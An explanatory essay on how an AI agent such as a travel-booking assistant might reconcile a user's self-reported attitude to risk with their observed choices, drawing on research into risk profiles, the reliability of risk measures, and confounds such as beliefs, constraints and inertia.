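# When a user's choices contradict their stated attitude to risk, and when an AI should change their risk profile

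## What is a user's risk profile, and why would an AI need one?

A risk profile is the category an adviser assigns to a person to decide how much risk to take, or to recommend, on that person's behalf. Financial advisers have long sorted clients into groups such as conservative, moderate and aggressive. The same problem arises outside finance with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because an agent that books a flight or moves money has to choose among options with uncertain outcomes. Two obvious sources of information about how much risk a user would accept are self-report, which is what the user says about their own attitude to risk, and observed behaviour, which is the choices under uncertainty that the AI or its operator has recorded.

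Suppose a traveller signs up with an AI travel agent and describes themselves as cautious. On each of the next four trips, the agent offers a three-hour layover and a forty-minute one, and the traveller picks the forty-minute one. Their bookings imply a different risk profile from their self-report. This is a mismatch, and the agent has to handle it on the fifth trip, if only by choosing which flight to list first.

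Companies already offer agents of this sort. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. United Airlines, by contrast, has banned AI agents from booking its flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Mills (2026) pointed out in *Seeking Value* that even a loose request for a trip to New York has to end in an itinerary precise enough to book. An agent that books a connecting flight therefore has to choose how long the layover is, and so how likely the traveller is to miss the next plane, even if the traveller never mentioned risk.

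### Risk attitude and the risk premium

A person's risk attitude is their disposition to accept or avoid uncertain outcomes, given what they value and believe. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers for Rethink Priorities funded by OpenAI, uses an example to show why values and beliefs alone don't determine what someone will choose. Two diners both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a meal at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table. One tries it anyway, while the other books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only the diners' values and the odds, and applied the same rule to both, would choose the wrong restaurant for one of them.

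The standard way to compare uncertain options is by expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Take a coin flip that pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Now offer a choice between the flip and a sure 3. A risk-neutral person takes the flip, since 4.5 is more than 3. A sufficiently risk-averse person takes the 3. A risk-seeking person takes the flip too, so this choice alone cannot tell risk seeking from neutrality; for that one would have to raise the sure amount above 4.5 and see who still wants to gamble. (The numbers stand for value to the person rather than for dollars, because an extra dollar may matter less to someone who already has many.)

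A person's risk premium is the expected value they will give up for certainty. Someone who would accept no less than a sure 3 in place of the flip has a premium of 1.5, a third of the flip's expected value. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that premiums of 20% to 50% are common. They also report that between 56% and 81% of participants in lottery experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury were risk averse, depending on the condition. An AI that maximised expected value would therefore take more risk than most of its users want.

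They also give a travel version. A long layover has a 40% chance of a 14-hour journey and a 60% chance of a 16-hour one. A short layover has a 40% chance of 8 hours and a 60% chance of 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so choosing the long layover looks risk averse and choosing the short one looks risk seeking. That inference holds only if each extra hour is equally bad for the traveller. Someone with a meeting in ten hours is certain to miss it with the long layover, so they will book the short one however cautious they are.

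### Tolerance, capacity and perceived risk

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to take. Risk capacity is how much loss a person can bear, given their means, commitments and time horizon. A retired traveller with nothing planned for tomorrow can bear a missed connection, but a traveller joining a cruise that sails tonight cannot, and either might be bold or timid by temperament. Perceived risk is how dangerous the person thinks an option is. If a traveller who says they are cautious believes that airlines hold the plane for late passengers, a forty-minute connection does not seem risky to them, and booking one is not evidence against their self-report.

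Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, designed an experiment to separate perceived risk from risk attitude. Six language models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind, assigned urgency levels to patients and invested a portfolio. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted their decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive, and estimated how the decisions depended on the ratings. Two participants who act differently may share a risk attitude but see different dangers; if they see the same danger, their attitudes differ. The separation was less clean in the drone task, where participants gave the rating after the run and it may have reflected how the run went. A booking history doesn't allow the separation at all, because it records decisions without ratings of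 the danger.

The experiment also gives a reason for an AI to have the user's profile. Five of the six models kept the same order, from cautious to aggressive, across all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive of the six with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models covered a much narrower range of risk attitudes than the human participants. An agent without a profile for its user therefore acts on the underlying model's attitude, which will suit some users and be far too bold or too timid for others. The tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since had successors that may fall elsewhere in the human range, but nothing suggests that a newer model would happen to match each user.

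### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish a person's stated preference, which is the one they report, from their revealed preference, which is the one that best explains what they do. The traveller's stated preference is for safety, but their revealed preference seems to be for short journeys, even at some risk. A revealed preference is an inference, so its reliability depends on which other explanations someone has checked.

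Both kinds of evidence can be judged by their reliability and convergent validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error, and researchers often estimate it by asking the same people again. If many users call themselves cautious in January and adventurous in March, though nothing in their lives has changed, the question has low reliability. Convergent validity is how closely different measures of the same thing agree. People can answer a questionnaire the same way every time even if their answers agree poorly with what they do. A mismatch between a user's answers and choices may then come from the measures and be only weak evidence about the user.

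### One question, five classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a very simple way to put users into profiles. The AI asks the user how willing they are to take risks, from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). The question comes from a large German survey by the economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, and Clatterbuck's group finds their evidence for it fairly encouraging. The answer puts the user in one of five classes, each illustrated by how a traveller of that class behaves before an international flight.

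| Class | Answer | Arrival at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk aversion | 0–1 | 6 hours before |
| Additional risk aversion | 2–3 | 4 hours before |
| Default (average aversion) | 4–6 | 3 hours before |
| Additional risk love | 7–8 | 2 hours before |
| Extreme risk love | 9–10 | 1 hour before |

The developer prepares an agent for each class and labels the possible actions in its field from extremely safe to extremely risky. Experts could assign the labels, or the developer could derive them from data, for instance by ranking actions by risk premium. The most cautious agent might plan as though one of the worst 5% of outcomes would happen. If the traveller with the tight connections answered 2, their agent would send them to the airport four hours early.

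The arrival times are only illustrations, and nobody has shown that people who answer 2 arrive four hours before a flight or would want an agent to make them. The middle class is risk-averse rather than risk-neutral, which fits the finding that most people are risk-averse. A small change in a user's answer can also move them to a different class. If they answer 3 today and 4 next month, the agent will have them arrive at the airport an hour later. How much that matters depends on how reliable the question is.

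Building the menu of agents looks feasible. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), researchers gave a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, written personas that described an attitude to risk. The model then played a foraging game in which richer locations carried a higher chance of attack by a predator. Across eight personas, the model took more risk as the described attitude became more risk-tolerant, and the researchers kept three clearly separate profiles: averse, neutral and risky. It is still unclear whether a persona written for a foraging game would also hold at an airport.

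### Why coarse classes

Instead of assigning each user to a coarse class, an AI could present a series of gambles, find the point at which the user switches from the safe option to the risky one, and compute a personal risk parameter from it. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against this, mainly because the result changes with the method, the size of the stakes and the wording. Even the ranking of people from most to least risk-averse differs from one method to another. A model fitted finely to such data will overfit, which coarse classes are less prone to do. It will reproduce the accidents of the choices it has seen and predict the next ones badly.

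Risk parameters also pose a theoretical problem, because each one belongs to a formula and economists have not agreed on which formula to use. The same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which makes them hard to place on a simple scale from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Different theories seem to fit different people, and perhaps the same person at different times.

Coarse classes also have a drawback, since everyone who answers 4, 5 or 6 starts with the same agent. The proposed remedy is to let each agent learn within its own field, from the user's choices and from questions such as whether the last layover was too long. What it learns about investments would not affect its decisions about health. This design is reasonable but untested. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest only that ready-made classes "may outperform" calibration by learning. They did not test this, and they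 allow that newer techniques combining several kinds of data could do better.

### Proxy or tool

The choice of method reflects a disagreement about what the AI is for. On the proxy model, the AI represents its user, so it should copy the user's risk attitude and act as the user would. On the off-the-shelf tool model, the AI is an instrument for getting good results. Its developers fix its risk attitude or keep it within limits, and the user chooses from a menu of agents using each one's track record, such as the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports.

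Retirement plans already offer menus like this. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from the broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. The conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, while the aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. The menu has no all-stock portfolio. A saver can choose from it without knowing anything about risk parameters.

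Which model seems right depends largely on whether a risk attitude matters in itself or only as a means. Suppose an adviser stakes a cautious saver's retirement money on a wild bet, and it pays off. If the saver was cautious only to end up with enough money, they have lost nothing, which suits the tool model. If they mind having their savings gambled with, the adviser has wronged them despite the gain, which suits the proxy model. The proxy model is most convincing when the AI speaks in the user's name, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings, because an assistant much bolder than its user gives other people a false impression of the user.

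The way people use professional advisers supports the tool model. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people let advisers manage their investments, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence outweighs the difference between their goals. It also finds that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment, so the argument applies much better to a flight-booking agent than to an assistant that runs someone's whole life. Clatterbuck and colleagues also lean towards the tool model on balance. They add that some users have reckless attitudes that no developer should copy, and that a saver who plays safe in every decision may retire with much less than they wanted.

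Their five classes combine features of both models, however. The developer fixes the set of classes, as with a tool, but the user's self-report determines which class they are given, so the assignment looks like an attempt to reflect the user's own attitude to risk. If the user's choices then contradict their self-report, a proxy may be misrepresenting its user, whereas for a tool the mismatch matters only if another class would serve the user better.

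For the traveller with four tight connections, the scheme would usually have the agent learn to offer shorter layovers without changing their general risk class. Clatterbuck and colleagues also say the AI may match the user with a different risk profile if behaviour is "very incongruous" with the self-report, but they don't say how to judge this. They defend both observed behaviour and self-report by comparing each with hypothetical gambles, so neither argument establishes which should take priority when the two conflict. They also don't say whether four bookings are enough to justify a change, whether a habit with flights should change how an AI handles the same person's savings, or whether anyone has to ask the traveller first.

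## How well do self-reports and choices measure a person's attitude to risk?

The traveller who calls themselves cautious but keeps booking forty-minute connections has given the agent two indications of their attitude to risk, and either could be wrong. Researchers measure this attitude in three main ways: they ask people how willing they are to take risks, have them choose between gambles, and count the risky things they do in ordinary life, such as smoking. Economists have tended to trust the gambles most, since anyone can claim to be bold when nothing is at stake. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, note that critics in both economics and psychology suspect self-reports are little more than "cheap talk". But when people are tested again years later, they describe themselves in much the same way, while their choices in standard gambling tasks are far less steady.

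### The general risk question

*Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analyses about 22,000 adults' answers to the 0-to-10 question behind the five-class menu. The answers come from the 2004 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. In translation, the question is whether the respondent is "generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or tries to avoid them. The most common answer was 5, the average was 4.4, and roughly 7% chose 0.

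The question includes no stakes or odds, so the answers might partly reflect perceived risk. To test whether the answers were related to choices over real money, Dohmen and colleagues sent interviewers to the homes of another 450 adults. Each answered the general question and then, at least twenty minutes and 85 questions later, worked through a table with 20 rows. Every row offered a choice between a 50% chance of €300 and a sure amount, which rose from €0 in the first row to €190 in the last. Participants had a one-in-seven chance of receiving the result of one of their choices, picked at random.

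A person's switching point is the row where they give up the gamble for the sure amount. About 78% of participants switched to a sure amount below €150, the gamble's expected value, which makes them risk averse. People who had given higher answers held out for larger sure amounts. That remained true after the researchers controlled for gender, age, height, income and much else, so the answers help predict real choices.

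The answers predict switching points only weakly, however. Taking the table's steps as €10 each, the regression puts the switching point about €6 higher for each extra point on the scale. People who gave the same answer still differed from one another with a standard deviation of about €65, which means that about two thirds of them were within €65 of their average if their switching points followed a bell curve. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.23, where 0 would mean that one measure is no help in predicting the other and 1 would mean that it predicts the other exactly. The answers therefore account for roughly 5% of the variation in switching points.

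The survey also asked about willingness to take risks in five parts of life. The averages were 3.6 for career, 3.5 for sports and leisure, 2.9 for both driving and health, and 2.4 for money. From the menu of agents that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose, a German who gave average answers would get the default agent based on the general question and a more cautious one based on the question about money. A developer who changes the question may therefore change which agent many users get.

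Correlations between the six answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of their variation. People who are bold in one part of life tend to be bold in others, though there are many exceptions.

Dohmen and colleagues then compared the answers with whether respondents said they owned stocks, played sports, were self-employed or smoked. The general question helped predict all four, but the question about the matching area of life predicted each one better. People who were one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11.7 percentage points more likely to live in a household that owned stocks (the overall rate was 34%). A one standard deviation difference on the general question was associated with a difference of only 2.9 points. Answers about financial risk did not help predict who smoked. A travel agent would probably learn more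 from a question about missed connections than from one about risk in general, though the survey included no question that specific.

### The price list

The best-known choice task comes from Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Participants choose between two lotteries in each of ten rows. Lottery A, the safer one, pays either $2.00 or $1.60. Lottery B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises by ten percentage points from each row to the next. Economists call this kind of task a multiple price list.

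| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person takes A in the first four rows and B from the fifth row on. Everyone should take B in the last row, where it pays $3.85 for certain. Someone who takes A through row 6 and switches to B at row 7 gives up 51 cents of expected value in row 6 to avoid the risk of getting only 10 cents.

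To turn a switching point into a number, Holt and Laury assume that a person values an amount of money x at x raised to the power 1 − r. At r = 0 the person is risk neutral, and higher values of r mean more risk aversion. For example, if r = 0.5, the value of money is its square root. In row 6, A is then worth 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 ≈ 1.35 and B is worth 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 ≈ 1.30, so the person takes A. In row 7, A is worth 1.37 and B is worth 1.47, so they switch. Any r between 0.41 and 0.68 gives the same six safe choices, and Holt and Laury label this range "risk averse". They label someone who switches one row earlier "slightly risk averse" and someone who switches one row later "very risk averse".

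A whole list yields one switching point, and a moment's inattention can move a participant into the next category. Some people have no clear switching point. In their first list, 28 of the 212 participants went back to A after choosing B. Holt and Laury counted everyone's safe choices rather than relying on a switching point.

People's choices also depend on the size of the stakes. With the small prizes above, about two thirds of participants made more than four safe choices. When the researchers multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid them in cash, the share rose to about 81%. Multiplying hypothetical prizes made no significant difference. Participants always completed the real high-stakes list after a small-stakes one, so practice may have contributed to the increase. Still, an AI that inferred a user's attitude to risk from small purchases might find that the user was much more careful with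 a large one.

Some of what looks like risk aversion in a price list may be confusion about the task. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, gave 97 economics students two tasks each, a price list and a simpler task in which they picked one gamble from a short menu. Twenty-five of the students completed only one of the two correctly. Between their first and last choices, the students practised by rolling dice and writing down what they would have won. Those who made mistakes in these records tended to choose more cautiously in the price list afterwards, but not in the simpler task.

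### Counts of risky acts

Surveys about health and crime often ask how many cigarettes a person smokes a day, or how many alcoholic drinks they have had in the past week, instead of asking about attitudes or using gambles. Psychologists call these questions frequency measures. Because they concern real behaviour with real consequences, they are the closest of the three types of measure to an agent's record of bookings.

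An agent's log of flights is exact, but respondents report these counts themselves, so memory and embarrassment can distort them. Both counts and logs are also limited by the options people have, whereas a choice task gives everyone the same options. People who own no car have little chance to drive dangerously, and a traveller whose airport has only one daily connection to Lisbon can't choose a longer layover.

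### How steady each measure is

The largest comparison of the three approaches is *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues. It covers 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. Because the panels had tested the same people at least twice, the researchers could compute 74,264 correlations between earlier and later scores.

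Such a retest correlation can be low because the measure is full of random error or because people have really changed. To separate the two, Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a curve to the correlations:

retest correlation after t years = reliability × [1 − c × (1 − sᵗ)]

c is the share of the reliable variation that comes from factors that can change, and s is how well that part persists from one year to the next. At t = 0 the term in brackets equals 1, so the curve starts at the reliability.

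The estimated reliability was 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks, 0.60 for counts of risky acts and 0.25 for choice tasks. This means that about three quarters of the differences between people in a typical choice task are random error. The tasks were less reliable even though most of them involved a series of choices, while most of the self-report measures were a single question.

Counts varied widely across areas of life, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour, while self-reports stayed between 0.52 and 0.66 and choice tasks between 0.21 and 0.33. A developer deciding how far to trust counts of behaviour would therefore need to consider which behaviour was counted.

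Mata and colleagues found that retest correlations after five years were about 0.5 for self-reports and about 0.2 for choices between lotteries, with considerable uncertainty about the second figure. The correlation for self-reports hardly declined over ten years and was close to the roughly 0.6 found for major personality traits.

All these figures concern people's rank relative to others, which can stay the same while a whole population grows more cautious. Mata and colleagues report that self-reported willingness to take risks falls as people get older. In the German survey, people thirty years apart in age differed by about one point on the general question. That difference is small, but an AI that uses fixed cut-offs for its classes could still move some long-standing users into a more cautious class just because they have aged.

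### How far the measures agree

Different measures mostly don't identify the same people as bold. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.15 between self-reported willingness to take risks and choice tasks, 0.06 between self-reported willingness and counts of risky acts, and 0.02 between choice tasks and those counts. Self-reports correlated moderately with one another, at 0.41, but choice tasks did so at only 0.20.

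These averages mix measures from different parts of life, such as willingness to take risks at work and the number of drinks last week, which few people would expect to agree closely. Pairs of measures of the same kind, or about the same subject, agreed better. But more reliable pairs did not agree noticeably better than less reliable ones, and reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement.

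When data are pooled from dozens of surveys, few respondents have taken many of the measures. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, avoided this problem by giving 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a full day of tests in Basel or Berlin. The 39 measures included the general risk question, a price list, a game about turning over cards and a questionnaire about alcohol. The average correlation between self-reports and choice tasks was 0.06, even lower than in the pooled data. It was 0.13 between self-reports and counts, and 0.03 between tasks and counts.

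Whether a participant counted as risk-seeking depended on the choice task. Compared with a risk-neutral player, none of the participants were risk-seeking in a game where they pumped up a balloon that might burst, but 79% were in the card game. Only 13% of participants fell on the same side of neutral in all six tasks that allowed the comparison, and about 9% would have done so by chance. An AI that watched a user play only the balloon game would have judged them cautious, but would probably have judged them risk-seeking after the card game.

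Frey and colleagues repeated the tests with 109 of the participants six months later. Retest correlations averaged 0.68 for self-reports, 0.65 for counts and 0.46 for choice tasks. The figure for choice tasks is well above the 0.25 in the pooled data, but it is imprecise because so few people were retested. They also extracted a general factor, a single score that summarises what the measures have in common. It reflected the self-reports and counts but almost nothing from the choice tasks, and its retest correlation was 0.85. This is a good reason to ask a user several questions about risk instead of one.

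### What can distort a self-report

High reliability does not rule out a lasting bias. If someone always rates themselves two points bolder than they are, their answers will be steady and a retest won't reveal the exaggeration. Dohmen and colleagues mention self-serving bias, inattention and strategic motives among the reasons people might misreport their attitudes. For example, a person who wants to seem adventurous may overstate their willingness to take risks, as may an investor who wants access to riskier funds.

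Memory is another source of error in self-reports, and perhaps also the reason they are so steady. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer by recalling episodes from their lives, and that they tend to recall the same typical ones each time. The answer in effect summarises many past choices, which no short task can do, but it can mislead if the recalled episodes are unrepresentative. A traveller who vividly remembers the one night they spent on an airport floor and has forgotten thirty smooth connections may call themselves cautious every time anyone asks.

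Recent gains or losses may also affect the answer. Researchers can check this with a survey that questioned the same households in 2007 and 2009, before and after the financial crisis. People may also interpret the words "in general" differently from one day to the next. A user who has just been thinking about skiing may answer differently from one who has just been thinking about a mortgage.

The best evidence for self-reports is that they agree with other people's descriptions. Frey and colleagues cite a review of research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them. Behavioural tasks correlated with those descriptions at about 0.1. Friends may share a person's mistaken self-image, but they have also seen the person act, and vanity alone is unlikely to produce that much agreement.

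### How much mismatch random error produces

Suppose that self-reports and choices measured one identical trait, so that every disagreement between them came from random error. Each score would be the sum of the trait and an error of its own. If the errors are unrelated, only the trait can make the two scores rise and fall together. Their correlation then equals the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For a self-report and a typical choice task it is

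√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39.

If each score is measured in standard deviations above or below the average user, a correlation of 0.39 means that the gap between a user's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.39)) ≈ 1.10. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 37% of users would appear to contradict themselves by more than one standard deviation, and about 7% by more than two, even though nobody's attitude differs between the two measures.

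The standard deviation on the general risk question is about 2.4 points, roughly the width of one class on the five-class menu. An AI that treated every gap of about one class as a real conflict would therefore challenge more than a third of its users without good reason.

By the same calculation, if behaviour were as reliable as the average count of risky acts (0.60), the highest possible correlation would also be about 0.60. The table compares both cases with the correlation that Bagaïni and colleagues observed and with the correlation expected between two measures that have nothing in common.

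| Assumption | Correlation | Gap above 1 standard deviation | Gap above 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, behaviour reliability 0.60 | 0.60 | 26% | 2% |
| Same trait, behaviour reliability 0.25 | 0.39 | 37% | 7% |
| Observed for self-reports and choice tasks | 0.15 | 44% | 13% |
| Nothing in common | 0 | 48% | 16% |

If a user's behaviour is as noisy a measure as a choice task, a gap of one standard deviation between the two measures is very weak evidence. It occurs in 37% of users if the measures capture the same trait and in 48% if they are unrelated. A gap of two standard deviations is more informative because it is about twice as common when the measures are unrelated. Even so, an AI with a million users would find 70,000 such gaps from random error alone.

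Random error explains only part of the disagreement. The observed correlation of 0.15 is well below the ceiling of 0.39. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.38, a rough estimate of how closely self-reports and choice tasks would agree if neither contained any error. The same division for self-reports and counts gives about 0.10, so random error explains very little of their disagreement. Frey and colleagues made this kind of correction for each pair of measures in their own data, and the gap between self-reports and choice tasks remained. They also warn that the correction becomes untrustworthy when reliability is very low, as it is for many choice tasks. It seems safe to conclude that self-reports and choice tasks overlap only in part.

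The traveller's case depends on how many users take the forty-minute connection when the agent offers it, and the agent may not have looked that up. Suppose the traveller answered 2 on the general question, about one standard deviation below average. If their four bookings put them one standard deviation above the average user, the gap is two standard deviations and random error is a less likely explanation. But if most users take the connection, the traveller's bookings are average and the gap is only one standard deviation, which is unremarkable.

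### Why a long record may be worth more than a laboratory task

A log of someone's real decisions, kept by an AI or a company, is not one of the three kinds of measure, but there are reasons to expect it to have a reliability above 0.25. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks are highly structured, which may mask a person's usual tendencies, and that they partly measure skill with numbers. Frey and colleagues add that the prizes may be too small for participants to care about. None of these problems applies when a traveller chooses a real layover on the way to a wedding.

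A log also grows. When errors are independent they tend to cancel out, and the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool of psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average of k observations that each have reliability ρ:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one booking were as reliable as a whole choice task, which may overstate its reliability, four bookings would have a combined reliability of 0.57 and ten would reach 0.77. The traveller's four flights would then be almost as good a measure as their answer to the general question, and with more flights, the bookings would become the better measure. Even if the record of behaviour were perfectly reliable, random error in a single question would leave about 13% of users with a gap of more than one standard deviation between their answer and their behaviour.

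The formula overstates the gain in reliability from combining measurements if their errors are not independent. When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, its retest reliability hardly improved. Bookings could easily have the same problem. If all four of the traveller's trips were to the same Monday meeting, with the same arrival deadline, whatever led them to choose the short layover on the first trip also influenced the other three choices. A log can also be very reliable and still be a poor measure of attitude to risk. Smoking counts were the most reliable of all, at 0.91, and much of that reliability presumably comes from addiction. Likewise, ten identical bookings would let the agent predict the eleventh with some confidence, even if the traveller's reason for them had nothing to do with risk.

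## What else could explain what a user does?

Even a perfectly reliable record of a user's choices doesn't show their risk attitude, because other causes can produce the same choices. A standard formula from finance makes the problem easy to see. Suppose an investor divides their savings between stocks and a safe asset such as cash, and cares only about the average return and how widely returns vary. The best share to hold in stocks is then

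share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance).

The expected excess return is how much more the investor expects stocks to earn than the safe asset. The variance is the square of the volatility, which is the standard deviation of yearly returns. Economists call this the mean-variance rule.

Suppose a client holds 60% of their portfolio in stocks with a volatility of 16%, which gives a variance of 0.16² = 0.0256. If the client expects an excess return of 6%, their risk aversion is 0.06 / (0.60 × 0.0256) ≈ 3.9. If they expect 3%, it is about 1.95. The same portfolio fits a fairly cautious client who expects 6% and a client half as risk averse who expects 3%, so an adviser could watch it for years without learning which one they have.

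The traveller who keeps booking forty-minute connections poses the same problem. The short layover gets them there 140 minutes sooner than the three-hour one. Suppose missing the connection would delay them by eight hours, or 480 minutes. A risk-neutral traveller, who cares only about average travel time, should take the short layover if they think the chance of missing the connection is below 140/480, or about 29%. If they think it is 5%, the short layover saves them almost two hours on average, and even a cautious person might take it.

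### Beliefs about the odds

*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) examines how far investors' expectations explain their portfolios. It matches 46,419 survey responses from American customers of the fund manager Vanguard, collected from 2017 to 2020, with what the respondents held. In a tenth of the responses, the customer expected stocks to return −1% or less over the next year, and in another tenth, 10% or more. Under the mean-variance rule, someone who expects stocks to do worse than cash should hold none, however high their risk tolerance.

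Optimists held only slightly more in stocks. For each extra percentage point of return they expected, investors held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. With the 20% volatility that Giglio and colleagues assume, the rule predicts an increase of 6.25 points for someone with a risk aversion of 4. Risk aversion would have to be 36 for the rule to predict an increase as small as 0.7, and experiments usually put it between 3 and 10.

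The same investors held 67.5% of their portfolios in stocks on average. If they expected an excess return of 6%, the rule would imply a risk aversion of only about 2.2. An AI could therefore class these people as extremely timid if it looked at how their holdings varied with their expectations, or as rather bold if it looked at how much they held.

Beliefs can also last long enough to look like a trait. Stable differences between people accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in expectations, and age, gender and wealth explained little of it. A persistent optimist may take more risk than other people for years, and an AI can't identify optimists from their demographics.

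An AI travel agent could, however, ask users how many travellers in a hundred they think miss a given connection. If a user who booked a short layover gives an estimate far below the true figure, that belief may explain the booking. This explanation becomes more likely if they switch to the long layover once they know the odds. One question may not be enough. Giglio and colleagues measured each person's expected return in two ways and found a correlation of only 0.49 between the two measures. Combining the measures to reduce random error raised the estimated effect of beliefs on portfolios by about 70%.

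### Constraints and missing options

A user can only choose from what is available. Most Vanguard customers find it hard to borrow money to invest, so their share in stocks can't go above 100%. With a volatility of 16% and an expected excess return of 6%, an investor with a risk aversion of 2.3 would want to hold almost exactly 100% in stocks. Anyone less risk averse would want more but end up with the same portfolio. This limit affects many people, since a tenth of the respondents had 99.9% or more of their portfolio in stocks.

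Taxes can also discourage investors from adjusting their holdings, because an investor who sells at a profit in an ordinary account may owe tax. Giglio and colleagues compared ordinary and tax-advantaged accounts among respondents who had both. Each extra percentage point of expected return was associated with 1.2 percentage points more in stocks in the ordinary accounts and 1.4 in the tax-advantaged ones. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if taxes discouraged adjustment. Differences between people's risk attitudes can't explain it, because the same people held both accounts.

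A travel agent should save the options it offered along with the one the user picked. Suppose a traveller books a tight connection. If the longer layover cost $200 more or would have made them late for a meeting, the booking is weak evidence of their attitude to risk. Choosing the most extreme option offered is also weak evidence, since the user may have wanted something beyond it. If the traveller takes a longer connection as soon as a cheap one appears, the limited options probably explain the earlier choice.

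### Inertia

Many people didn't choose the portfolio they hold. Giglio and colleagues cite a study of Vanguard retirement savers whose employers had enrolled them automatically. After twelve months, 89% still had all their money in the default investment. The risk in those accounts shows what the plan's designers chose, and perhaps that the savers didn't object.

Even people who pick their own investments adjust them rarely. After correction for random error in beliefs, investors who replaced less than 0.5% of their portfolio in a typical month held 0.7 percentage points more in stocks for each extra point of return they expected, compared with 1.8 points for those who replaced more than 4%. The increase was 3.6 points for investors who traded often, logged in at least seven times a month, felt extremely confident in their forecasts and held tax-advantaged accounts. This last estimate is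 imprecise, but it implies a risk aversion of about 7, which is in the usual experimental range. Inattention, infrequent trading and measurement error therefore explain much of the apparent risk aversion of 36.

Changes in investors' beliefs barely predicted when they would trade, but when they did trade, the changes helped predict whether they bought or sold and how much. An active choice is therefore better evidence than an unchanged setting. An agent can tell the two apart if its log records whether the user picked an option, accepted one the agent had already selected, or did nothing.

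### Misunderstanding

People can also take a risk without knowing that it exists. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites a survey of people who had recently started investing without an adviser. Almost half didn't know that they might lose money. Someone who buys shares without knowing this may be as cautious as they say they are.

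Confusion can also make people look more cautious, as it seems to have done for the economics students who made mistakes while practising for a price list. It can be hard to distinguish from some kinds of risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people treat low, middling and high probabilities differently, and that researchers struggle to tell whether this is an attitude to risk or an error in reasoning. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket may enjoy a long shot or may not know how unlikely they are to win.

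Some people dislike options simply because the probabilities are unknown, which Clatterbuck and colleagues describe as ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse traveller might avoid a short connection at an unfamiliar airport but take it once the agent told them that 3% of passengers miss it.

An AI can test a user's understanding by asking what would happen if things went badly. If the user can't say, the AI should explain it and offer the choice again. A user who then chooses differently was probably confused before, unless the explanation pushed them towards an answer.

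### Plans abandoned after losses

Some users know the risks and decide in advance how much to take, but act differently once they start losing. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2023), Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues studied 187,521 customers of an online broker, whose trades were mostly bets on currencies with borrowed money. For every trade, customers had to set a loss and a gain at which it would close automatically. They could change either limit later or close the trade themselves, so the records show both what they planned and what they did.

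The most common plan, and the usual one for 46% of traders, was to set the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, so that they would leave early if they were losing and stay longer if they were winning. In practice, they did the reverse. When a trade was losing, they most often moved the loss limit further away, and when it was winning, they tended to sell before it reached the gain limit. Traders closed fewer than 40% of positions at a loss, but their losses were much larger than their gains.

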